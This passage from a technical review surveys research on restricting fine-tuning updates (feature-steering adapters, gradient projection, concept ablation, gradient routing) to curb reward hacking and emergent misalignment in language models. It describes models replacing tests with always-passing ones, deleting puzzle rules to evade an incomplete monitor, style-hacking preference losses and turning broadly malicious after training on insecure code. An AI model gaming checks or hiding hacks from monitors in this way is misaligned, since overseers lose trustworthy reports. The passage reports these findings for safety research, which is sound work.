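With a threshold τᵢ of 0.5, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.3, −0.8 becomes −0.3, and 0.4 becomes 0. The adapter can therefore strengthen a feature, weaken it or leave it alone. A penalty on the total amount of steering keeps most entries of v at zero. The frozen decoder then turns v into a change in the activation:

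x + W_dec v

In practice the method also stops feature strengths from falling below zero, so weakening a feature can switch it off but do nothing more.

This restricts the update's directions but still leaves many parameters to train. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the dictionary had about 65,000 features, so W_a has about 150 million trainable entries. That is roughly seven times as many as in a rank-8 LoRA adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model.

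FSRL is closely related to LoRA. As long as no entry of z crosses its threshold, v is a linear function of x plus a constant. When the steered activation reaches a later weight matrix W, the output is

(W + W W_dec M W_a) x + a constant

where M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each feature being steered and a 0 for every other. The added term has the form of a LoRA product BA, with B = W W_dec M and A = W_a, and its rank is at most the number of steered features. Since M depends on x, the adapter acts like a LoRA update that selects its directions afresh for each token. The trained adapters steered an average of 95 features per token in Gemma-2-2B and 58 in Gemma-2-9B.

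Ferrao and colleagues prove this equivalence for a simplified network and use it to argue that the method is expressive enough for preference training. That expressiveness is also a drawback in a defence, because an update as expressive as LoRA's can produce many of the same exploits.

### Lower preference loss, broken mathematics

The adapter learned from pairs of better and worse answers that a reward model had scored beforehand. Despite the name, the model did not generate answers and earn rewards for them during training. The training objective was SimPO, whose loss falls as the better answer's average log-probability per token rises relative to the worse answer's. The baseline was full fine-tuning on the same objective. The tests were GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

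| Model | Training | Preference loss | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 6.99 | 53.45 | 30.11 | 55.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 4.40 | 50.28 | 61.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | FSRL | 2.58 | 7.05 | 41.95 | 56.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 6.09 | 75.73 | 33.86 | 61.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 77.78 | 58.24 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | FSRL | 2.46 | 0.00 | 43.69 | 62.08 |

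FSRL achieved 92% of full fine-tuning's reduction in preference loss on the smaller model and a larger reduction than full fine-tuning on the larger one. It destroyed performance on mathematics on both models. The dictionary can't be the only cause on the smaller model, since full fine-tuning did slightly more damage there. For the larger model, the fully fine-tuned version was a checkpoint released by SimPO's developers, so it differed from the FSRL version in other training settings as well as the type of update.

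The steered models could hardly write, running words together and mixing in stray symbols and characters from other languages. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B's win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20%. The zero on GSM8K may therefore partly come from answers that the marking program could not read. MMLU and TruthfulQA scores did not reveal this problem, as both are multiple-choice tests that a model can pass without writing coherently.

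Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed some features to extreme strengths. SimPO has no KL penalty and relies on a low learning rate to keep the model near its starting point. That works for full fine-tuning, but lowering the rate did little for FSRL in preliminary runs. The dictionary fixed the directions of the update but didn't limit its size along them, and a rank limit doesn't limit size either.

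Using fewer features did not protect the model either. The final version of the adapter for Gemma-2-2B steered 95 features per token and scored 7.05% on GSM8K. An earlier version steered 360, reached almost the same preference loss (2.60) and scored 44.05%. The earlier version also used a different dictionary and let feature strengths go negative, so steering more features may not be why it did better. Shuttleworth and colleagues' work on intruder dimensions makes that explanation plausible, though, because an update confined to fewer directions has to be larger along each.

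### Style as the proxy

Ferrao and colleagues could use the dictionary to see what the training changed. They had a language model sort the feature labels into two overlapping groups, "alignment" features for concepts such as honesty, ethics and refusal, and "style" features for elements such as punctuation, lists and headings. In Gemma-2-2B, the adapter raised style features' share of the active features by 155% and lowered alignment features' share by 44%. In Gemma-2-9B, the style share rose by 256% and the alignment share fell by 54%.

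They then switched off the adapter's steering of one group at a time and measured the preference loss again.

| Steering switched off | Loss, Gemma-2-2B | Loss, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Style mattered about 37 times as much per feature as alignment in the smaller model and about five times as much in the larger one. The sorting of features agreed only moderately with a human's for some groups. Allowing for the worst case, Ferrao and colleagues still put the ratios at about 22 and 3.

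They call this "style-hacking", and the collapse in win rates supports the name, because the preference loss kept improving while the answers became unreadable. The feature counts alone would be weaker evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, style features account for about half of all feature activity even before training, so switching off their steering removes most of what the adapter can act on, whether or not style is a proxy for quality. In Gemma-2-9B they account for only 16% to 21%, so the smaller effect there is more convincing.

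Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not steer the style features, which should have fixed the problem if those features were its cause. Gemma-2-9B still reached a preference loss of 2.62, lower than full fine-tuning's, so its adapter had learned to steer other features that served the proxy almost as well. Its GSM8K score recovered only to 18.57% and its win rate to 5.57%. Gemma-2-2B's loss stayed much higher, at 3.90, and its GSM8K score fell further, to 1.97%. TruthfulQA scores improved in both models.

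The dictionary thus made it possible to see the model pursuing a proxy, but did not prevent this or protect the model's abilities. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of dictionary more gently and does less harm. It steers features without training an adapter. For each kind of prompt, it records which features are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, then weakens the least preferred features while the model writes. It edits only features that are already active and never takes one below zero, so it cannot drive any feature to an extreme.

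On MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by a language model, DSPA raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 4.39 to 5.02. Scores on five multiple-choice tests changed by less than a point, but this is weak evidence that DSPA preserves abilities, because ordinary preference training hardly changed them either. However, DSPA also raised the MT-Bench scores for coding and mathematics, the kind of task that FSRL made the model much worse at. The features that distinguished preferred answers were again mostly stylistic, so the bias towards style seems to come from the preference data rather than FSRL's adapter.

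### Projecting gradients onto trusted directions

FSRL's dictionary contained a direction for almost anything, good or bad. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* permits far fewer, and takes them from training that the developer has reason to trust. The method works as follows:

1. Train the model for a few supervised steps on clean examples, which contain no loophole.
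2. For each weight matrix, break the resulting change into singular directions. Keep the K strongest output directions, u₁ to u_K, and their strengths, σ₁ to σ_K.
3. Start reinforcement learning on the real task. At each step, compute the ordinary gradient G for each matrix and replace it with its trusted part, UΛUᵀG.
4. Update the weights with the trusted part and discard the rest.

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each one by its share of the total strength, σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K). Suppose K is 2 and the strengths are 3 and 1. The part of the gradient along u₁ keeps three-quarters of its size, the part along u₂ keeps a quarter, and the part at right angles to both becomes zero. The projection doesn't restrict which inputs trigger the change. With K = 1, the projected gradient has the form u₁aᵀ for some vector a, so the method resembles a rank-1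 LoRA adapter whose output vector the developer has fixed.

The idea came from comparing a run that hacked with one that didn't. In the clean run, the strongest direction of the weight change at step 20 had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the strongest direction at step 80. In the hacking run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower on average and below 0.1 in some layers. Learning the hack had evidently changed the direction in which the weights were moving, though learning a new legitimate skill might do so too.

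The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. It compared the projection with ordinary reinforcement learning and with gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), two methods that favour solutions where small weight changes have little effect. The true reward came from tests without the loophole.

| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
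|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps as the model learned to exploit the loophole. With K = 1, the reward did not reach that level in 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, the model did not exploit the loophole for about 200 steps.

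These are the best results so far for restricting an update as a defense against reward hacking, but the final column makes the larger values of K look better than they are. If the batch settings count answers, they imply about 95 steps per epoch, so the two-epoch scores date from about step 190, shortly before the runs with K = 5 and 10 began reward hacking. The projection delayed hacking in those runs but did not prevent it.

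Slower learning could explain some of the delay. The projection removes most of the gradient and the weights in Λ shrink the rest, but every method used the same learning rate. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because the projected runs reached peak true rewards at least as high as the others. No baseline projected gradients onto K random directions, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of choosing clean directions from the benefit of allowing only a few.

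The optimizer can move an update out of the trusted directions even after the gradient has been projected onto them. Adam, which most developers use, rescales each entry of the gradient separately. If the only trusted direction is (3, 4), the projected gradient might be (3, 4), but Adam's first step would be close to (1, 1), which is outside that direction. To guarantee that the update stays within the trusted directions, a developer would have to project it after the optimizer computes it, or freeze U and train only what multiplies it.

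The method needs clean worked examples of the task before reinforcement learning begins. A developer with a well-understood mathematics dataset has them. Clean examples are hard to get for work that no one can yet demonstrate or check, and restricting updates to directions derived from easier work might block the new skill along with the hack. The study is preliminary. It used one model and one kind of loophole, and it did not test either problem.

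### Forbidding chosen concepts

A developer with few clean examples may still recognize an unwanted concept and try to keep the update away from it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for this purpose in 2025. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model in the ordinary way and records how its activations change. Candidate directions come either from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which those changes vary most, or from the features of a sparse autoencoder. A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate each candidate most strongly and picks the candidates related to the unwanted concept.

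The real fine-tuning starts again from the original model. At the chosen layers, the method replaces each activation h with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the forbidden directions. Later layers never receive that part of the activation, so the model cannot lower its loss by using it, and the gradient gives it no reason to learn to. After training, the developer removes the projection.

Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments across five model families. Each training set taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One consisted of dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, from which the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. On average, CAFT gave a worse combination of the two goals than methods that take the opposite approach and supply the unwanted trait during training. Inoculation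 prompting requests the trait in the prompt, and preventative steering adds a vector that produces it. Either way the model already shows the trait, so training has less reason to write it into the weights, and the developer withdraws the prompt or vector afterwards. (By the same logic, steering a model away from a bad direction during training can backfire.)

CAFT might do better if its forbidden directions were chosen more carefully. Riché and colleagues took them from an adapter trained on the unwanted trait in unrelated data, rather than from a model trained on the task itself, and considered only five candidate directions in each of three layers. Their confidence intervals were also wide, and their results varied greatly between experiments.

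Their own method, the inoculation adapter, supplies the unwanted trait through a frozen LoRA adapter while a second adapter learns the task. The developer then discards the frozen adapter. This strongly suppressed unwanted traits but also weakened the wanted ones somewhat. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as no intervention, which shows that the content of the direction mattered, and not just the presence of something extra during training. Trusted-direction projection still lacks this kind of control.

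A developer can also penalize movement along a direction without forbidding it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow harmful task. They compared a normal model with one that had already gone wrong and listed the dictionary features that had changed most. Then they tested which features were causes. A feature passed if strengthening it made the normal model misbehave and reversing it made the misaligned model behave better. During fine-tuning they added a penalty of

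λ × Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,base)²

for features that rise with misbehaviour, where zₖ is the feature's strength in the model being trained and zₖ,base its strength in the original. The penalty is zero until a feature exceeds its original strength. A mirror-image term covers features that fall with misbehaviour.

The penalty used features identified from bad financial advice and cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14%. The same features worked for data on health, law and other subjects, so the developer did not need to find new ones for each.

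Misalignment returned with longer training, even though the penalty was still in force. Tests of the model's internals suggested that other features or layers had taken over the role of the blocked ones. Something similar had happened in Gemma-2-9B when Ferrao and colleagues removed its style features. Both results are consistent with the fact that forbidding some directions leaves thousands of others available.

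### Protecting alignment by projection or by penalty

Several methods try to protect good behaviour in general, without naming a concept to avoid. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven in 2025, allowing each only a small set of examples of good behaviour. Three of the seven restrict directions:

- **Safe LoRA** takes the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its base version, and projects the adapter onto the space this difference defines.
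- **O-LoRA** trains one adapter on the good examples and another on the task, and pushes the two to use directions at right angles to each other.
- **Gradient projection** removes from each task gradient g the part that lies along a, the gradient on the good examples, leaving g − (g·a/a·a)a. A small step along what remains does not change the loss on those examples, to a first approximation.

The main alternative was a KL penalty calculated on the good examples.

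In one experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harm from spreading to other subjects, with about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers available. The KL penalty and a preference-based method gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere. Safe LoRA did worse than the other plotted methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that they left it out of the plots. Mixing the good examples into the training data helped only when they received extra weight, which hurt performance on the task.

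The other experiment trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, users who proposed an answer were always right, so the model learned to agree with them. It then confirmed false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. Gradient projection gave the best balance here, and the KL penalty was also promising, but the confidence intervals over six runs were wide.

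Safe LoRA failed again, and Azarbal and colleagues offer a reason. The difference between an instruction-tuned model and its base version captures what the tuning changed, such as a readiness to refuse harmful requests. Instruction tuning probably also makes models more inclined to agree with users. A projection that protects the results of tuning could therefore protect the tendency to agree, which the developer wants to avoid, along with the refusals.

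The KL penalty succeeded in the medical experiment, but Riché and colleagues found it the weakest of their baselines, even after choosing its best setting for each experiment. The two groups had different aims. The medical experiment was meant to keep the trained behaviour narrow, so a penalty on change elsewhere served that aim directly. Riché and colleagues wanted the good trait to spread to new situations without the bad one, and a general penalty on change holds back both. Developers using reinforcement learning usually have the second aim, because they want skills learned on training problems to carry over.

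A KL penalty requires prompts on which the model should stay the same, although the developer does not have to identify a direction. To choose those prompts, the developer still has to guess where the harm will appear. In the divisor experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented false agreement on that subject; examples about capital cities did not.

### Training with incomplete knowledge

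Restricting directions would add little if a developer could recognize every hack. In the LeetCode experiments with Qwen3-4B, a penalty based on a perfect detector was enough to reduce hacking to about 0%. Restrictions are therefore useful mainly if they still work when the detector misses some hacks.

The best evidence that they can comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, GRAFT, adds two small adapters to every MLP layer of a frozen model. Both are active while the model generates answers for the main task. If a monitor flags an answer as a hack, only the "forget" adapter learns from it, at double strength. Both adapters learn from the unflagged answers. The "retain" adapter also trains alone on a related task that has no loophole. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

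The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding a hack from the monitor. GRAFT controls which parameters an update changes but doesn't restrict the update's direction within each adapter.

The GRAFT experiments used Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, where the model solves an arithmetic puzzle and returns both its solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the replaced tests.

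A reward penalty based on this monitor stopped the model from replacing tests, but the model learned to delete the rule instead, in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of answers before the deletion step, and hacking of every kind was close to zero afterwards. In a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

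GRAFT probably handled the undetected hacks well because the model had little pressure to find them. Replacing the test already earned full reward, and training left that option open. A penalty removes the option and pushes the model to look for other hacks. GRAFT might have done worse if undetected hacks had earned more reward than the detected one or been easier to find. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, including some where detected and undetected hacks earned equal reward, GRAFT always avoided policies that exploited the monitor's blind spot. It also needed a reward penalty in those tasks, applied only when the retain adapter was active on its own.

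Another way to direct learning is to choose where an adapter starts. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) initialize LoRA's B matrix with the dictionary directions that differ most between safe and unsafe answers, then train the adapter to refuse harmful requests. With Gemma-2-9B, they report a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. Training can still turn B away from its starting directions unless the developer adds an optional penalty. The method also needs labelled examples of both kinds of answer, which are easy to collect for refusals but much harder to collect for a hack that no one has seen.

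Their theoretical argument for using a dictionary is weaker than it looks. They prove that comparing average activations directly leaves an error of √(r − 1) when r directions matter for safety, while a good enough dictionary can make the error arbitrarily small. But the direct method in the proof returns only a single vector, which cannot span r directions. A method that extracted several directions from the raw activations would not have this limit.

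In an experiment posted on an AI safety forum in 2026, the experimenter tried to do without labels on the model's answers, using Qwen3-4B and a scaled-down version of the LeetCode task with the replaceable tests. The experimenter averaged the difference in activations between hacked and clean solutions over about 20 pairs to get a "hacking" vector, and planned to use it as GRAFT uses its monitor, to decide which answers should train the removable adapter.

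The vector was too poor a detector for that. On a score from 0 to 1 that mostly rewards avoiding false alarms, no vector made without labels got above 0.5, and even one fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69. An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to work perfectly because its hacked answers came from a different model. Almost any meaningful direction could tell the two sources apart, and a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves seemed to work perfectly too.

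The experimenter then dropped the detector and used the vector only to set the starting values of two adapters, one pointing towards hacking and the other away from it. Both adapters then trained on every answer without restriction. With both active, the model hacked in 52.9% of its test answers. Deleting the adapter that had started in the hacking direction reduced this to 19.5%, and the model then solved 17.2% of the problems honestly.

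It isn't clear that the starting direction caused much of the reduction in hacking. When the signs were reversed, so that the developer kept the adapter that had started out pointing towards hacking, the model still hacked in only 22% of answers and solved 15%. The test used 32 problems, too few to draw a conclusion from such a gap. Much of the reduction may come from deleting half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half. GRAFT had a comparable control, in which both adapters learned from every answer and the developer deleted one at the end. That model hacked in roughly 22% of its answers. Without labels, neither experiment reduced hacking much below a fifth of answers.

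## When small updates spread misbehaviour more widely than large ones

A model that picks up bad behaviour in fine-tuning may show it only on tasks like those in training, or in everything it does. In the most thorough comparison so far, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code misbehaved on unrelated questions about ten times as often with low-rank adapters as with full fine-tuning. So even if small updates limit what a model can learn, they do not necessarily limit how widely bad behaviour spreads.

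### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to programming. For the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the figure was 4.7%.

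The model seems to have responded to what the insecure code implied about its author's character, not only to the code's flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training data presented the same kind of code as educational.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a plausible mechanism in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that had strengthened during harmful fine-tuning, and one of them corresponded to a "toxic persona". Steering the original model towards that feature made it misbehave, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a persona that was already in the model.

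A model can learn to write insecure code in two ways. It can learn the narrow skill of adding flaws when someone asks for code, or it can adopt a generally malicious character, which would write flawed code among other things. The narrow skill probably requires several new distinctions, while a single direction in the activations can strengthen the existing character. A model limited to a small update may therefore adopt the malicious character, because that requires less change. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, calls this "method-acting".

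A toy calculation shows how rank could matter. Suppose training must shift the output by 9 units towards insecure code. Moving one unit along the malicious direction shifts it by 3, and moving one unit along any of many narrow directions shifts it by 1. Gradient descent moves along each available direction in proportion to its effect. If the update can use only one direction, it uses the malicious one, which has the largest effect, and moves 3 units along it. If it can use the malicious direction and 63 narrow ones, it moves only 0.375 units along the malicious one, because the narrow directions produce seven-eighths of the shift.

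### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested whether the type of update matters. They trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and trained control models on secure answers to the same requests. The LoRA adapters had rank 32 and covered every linear layer. Both methods used a single pass over the data.

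They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, none about code, and collected 800 answers. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the instruction-following version of the model, for each random seed.

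| Seed | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full fine-tuning, insecure code | Full fine-tuning, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5.12 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Over seeds 1 to 4, LoRA averaged 3.41% and full fine-tuning 0.34%. (Drake and Eberstadt kept seed 0 as the reference run for later experiments.) The base model showed the same contrast, with 1.84% against 0.06%, so instruction tuning does not explain it. However, in one of the five runs, seed 4, the LoRA model was no more misaligned than its control, so the effect depends on more than the type of update.

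The main LoRA runs also used a different training program from full fine-tuning and half its learning rate. When Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA with the same program and learning rate as full fine-tuning, 3.50% of its answers were still misaligned, against 0.12% for full fine-tuning. They also varied the learning rate of full fine-tuning from 0.000003 to 0.00005, and in another run tripled the length of training. None of these full fine-tuning runs produced more than seven misaligned answers out of 800.

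Part of the gap arises because the model often answered ordinary questions with code after full fine-tuning on insecure code, which left few answers that could show misalignment. In the seed 0 run, 702 of 800 answers were code. The full fine-tuning run with the most prose, at a learning rate of 0.00001, gave 429 coherent prose answers, of which 1.6% were misaligned, compared with 6.1% for rank-32 LoRA with seed 0. Counting only prose therefore narrows the gap from about tenfold to about fourfold.

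### Rank, learning rate and the peak at intermediate ranks

Within LoRA, misalignment fell as the rank rose. In single runs at a learning rate of 0.00001, 10.4% of answers were misaligned at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Among answers in coherent prose, the rate also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

Drake and Eberstadt report that the narrow skill improved over the same range, based on a measure of insecure code that rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. Much of that rise may only reflect the model writing code more often, because the insecure share of its coherent code was almost the same at rank 1 (10.3%) as at rank 64 (10.2%). The training loss, which ended at 0.198 for rank 1 and 0.145 for rank 64, is better evidence that the larger adapter learned the task more thoroughly.

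That difference in loss leaves it unclear whether rank itself matters or only how far the adapter trains. To separate these, Drake and Eberstadt repeated the runs at the lowest and highest ranks with a lower and a higher learning rate.

| Rank | Learning rate | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose (%) | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.254 |
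| 1 | 0.00001 | 10.38 | 15.8 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 3.75 | 19.6 | 0.179 |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 5.12 | 8.1 | 0.155 |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 0.145 |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 0.142 |

Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would be worse at every learning rate, but at the lowest rate it was not. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter never learned to write code, while the model with the rank-64 adapter gave misaligned answers 5.12% of the time. The rank-64 adapter had the same capacity at all three rates, yet its misalignment varied eightfold. They conclude that rank and learning rate together determine a "dose" of training, and that they cannot attribute the decline to rank alone.

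As the loss falls from row to row in the table, the misalignment rate in prose rises from zero to 19.6% and then falls to 1.7%. Misalignment therefore appears when the adapter has started to learn the task and fades when it has learned the task well. The main rank-32 run fits this pattern less neatly. Its final loss was slightly lower than that of the rank-64 run at the same learning rate, but its misalignment rate in prose was about twice as high.

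The same pattern could reconcile these results with an earlier experiment at the research organization FAR.AI, where Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked around rank 50 and then fell again. If Cundy's smallest adapters had barely begun to learn the task, they would correspond to the rank-1 adapter at the lowest learning rate in Drake and Eberstadt's sweep. The decline from rank 1 to rank 64 would then correspond to the fall after Cundy's peak. Nobody has tested this by training Cundy's low-rank adapters at a higher learning rate.

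The peak is also uncertain because misalignment rates were only about 2%, and two of the questions, one about making a quick buck and one asking the model for a wish, accounted for most of the effect. Cundy had to store the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192 and lacked the memory to test full fine-tuning. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks. Cundy notes that this should not happen if tight constraints were the only cause.

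Full fine-tuning seems to differ from LoRA in more than the strength of training. At its lowest learning rate, it ended with a loss of 0.159, about the same as LoRA reached in the shared training program, but gave six misaligned answers in 800, compared with LoRA's 28. Checkpoints from the main seed 0 run also show no misaligned phase early in training, as the rate of misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75% from step 11 onwards.

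Still, the contrast depends on the settings compared. The best learning rate for LoRA is usually about ten times that for full fine-tuning. The runs closest to that ratio, rank-64 LoRA at 0.00003 and full fine-tuning at 0.000003, gave nearly equal rates of misaligned answers, 0.62% and 0.75% respectively. Rank-1 LoRA at 0.00003 gave 3.75%, so a gap remained for the smallest adapter. A developer who used a high rank and a well-tuned learning rate might see little of the effect.

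Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the size of the update matters, by penalizing full fine-tuning for moving the weights far from their original values. Misalignment stayed at or below 1.12%, and they infer that the structure of the update matters more than its size. The test is weaker than it looks, because even the lightest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%. Those models had hardly learned the task, so training put little pressure on them to adopt a malicious character.

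### What the adapter learns

A rank-1 adapter had enough storage for this task. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how many random sequences adapters can store, and found about 2.4 bits per parameter at rank 1 and 3.4 at rank 16 after very long training. A rank-1 adapter on every linear layer of Qwen2.5-32B has about 8.4 million parameters, enough to store about 20 million bits. The 6,000 training examples have at most 1,024 tokens each, so together they contain at most about six million bits by Thinking Machines' estimate of one bit per token. If capacity did limit the adapter, the limit was the number of directions available in each matrix or how much the adapter could learn in 750 steps.

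Drake and Eberstadt looked for the general route in the model's activations. They defined a misaligned direction as the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. When they added this direction to models that had not been through the same fine-tuning, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The cosine similarity between this direction and the shift caused by fine-tuning fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 under full fine-tuning. On a separate set of texts, every instruction-following model had shifted slightly away from the direction, with full fine-tuning again causing the largest shift away. The order of the methods is therefore more reliable than the claim that LoRA shifts activations towards the direction and full fine-tuning shifts them away from it.

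In the starting model, moving along this direction lowered the training loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction made almost no difference. After full fine-tuning the slope was only −0.004, which suggests that the model had learned a narrow skill and no longer needed the shortcut. This fits the argument from scarcity, but the slope for secure code was −0.37, so about 70% of the benefit had nothing to do with security flaws.

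*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler account of how a trait learned in one setting reaches others. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the riskier of two options in many scenarios, without labelling which was riskier. Afterwards the model could identify itself as a risk-taker. They put a rank-64 adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors pointed along the same line, so the adapter mostly added multiples of one direction, although it could have used up to 64.

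The adapter had in effect become a steering vector. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a steering vector from scratch, it generalized at least as well as LoRA on this task and two others. Because such a vector also acts on unrelated prompts, training a model to choose between options can change how it describes itself.

These results give the argument from scarcity mixed support. A rank-64 adapter learned a single direction although it had room for more, so training can favour a general trait even when capacity is not scarce. But less capacity did mean wider generalization in the two other tasks, where the model had to name a disguised city after training on its distances from other cities, or describe a function after training on its inputs and outputs. An adapter on one well-chosen layer generalized, while adapters on every layer barely did. Wang, Engels and colleagues think this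 is because the single-layer adapter overfitted less. They did not test insecure code or full fine-tuning.

Low-rank updates also tend to concentrate their effect in a few strong directions, as research on intruder dimensions found, so they are well suited to learning a general trait that needs only one direction. This tendency is useful when the developer wants the model to learn the general trait.

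### Where the contrast disappears

The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning has so far appeared only at one model size and with one kind of data. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their rank comparison on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. They ran each rank once at a single learning rate, so the smaller models might behave differently at other settings. Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code but showed only borderline misalignment, 1.7% against 0.5% for its control. They compared the two methods on only one other model, the closely related Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which gave 16 misaligned answers out of 400 after LoRA and one out of 160 after full fine-tuning.

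Openly harmful training data removes most of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA, even at 32 billion parameters. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same models on bad medical advice, which recommends harmful actions in plain language. With the instruction-following version, full fine-tuning gave 22.1% misaligned answers and LoRA 25.1%, while good medical advice gave 1% or less under either method. Full fine-tuning on the bad advice also gave about 24% misaligned answers in the 7-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning therefore does not generally protect against emergent misalignment.

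Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference by how far the task lies from general misbehaviour. Giving harmful advice is already close to being malicious, so a model that learns it with any method tends to become malicious too. Insecure code lies further away, and a model with enough degrees of freedom can learn to write it without becoming malicious. How openly harmful the data is doesn't explain the difference, because advice about extreme sports was the most openly harmful of their four datasets and gave only 6.4% under full fine-tuning. Their explanation is plausible, but when they measured distance directly, medical advice and code barely differed.

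This explanation may not fit GPT-4o, which became strongly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Betley and colleagues' result and later work on the model don't settle the matter, because the reports that Drake and Eberstadt cite don't establish whether the fine-tuning updated every weight. If it did, writing insecure code may be closer to general misbehaviour in GPT-4o than in Qwen.

### When steering away makes things worse

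If one direction carries the misalignment, a developer might try to push the model away from it during training. Drake and Eberstadt did this while fully fine-tuning a model on the bad medical advice. They subtracted the misaligned direction from the activations at a few middle layers during training, and stopped subtracting it before testing.

| Model | No steering (%) | Steered away (%) | Random direction (%) |
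|---|---|---|---|
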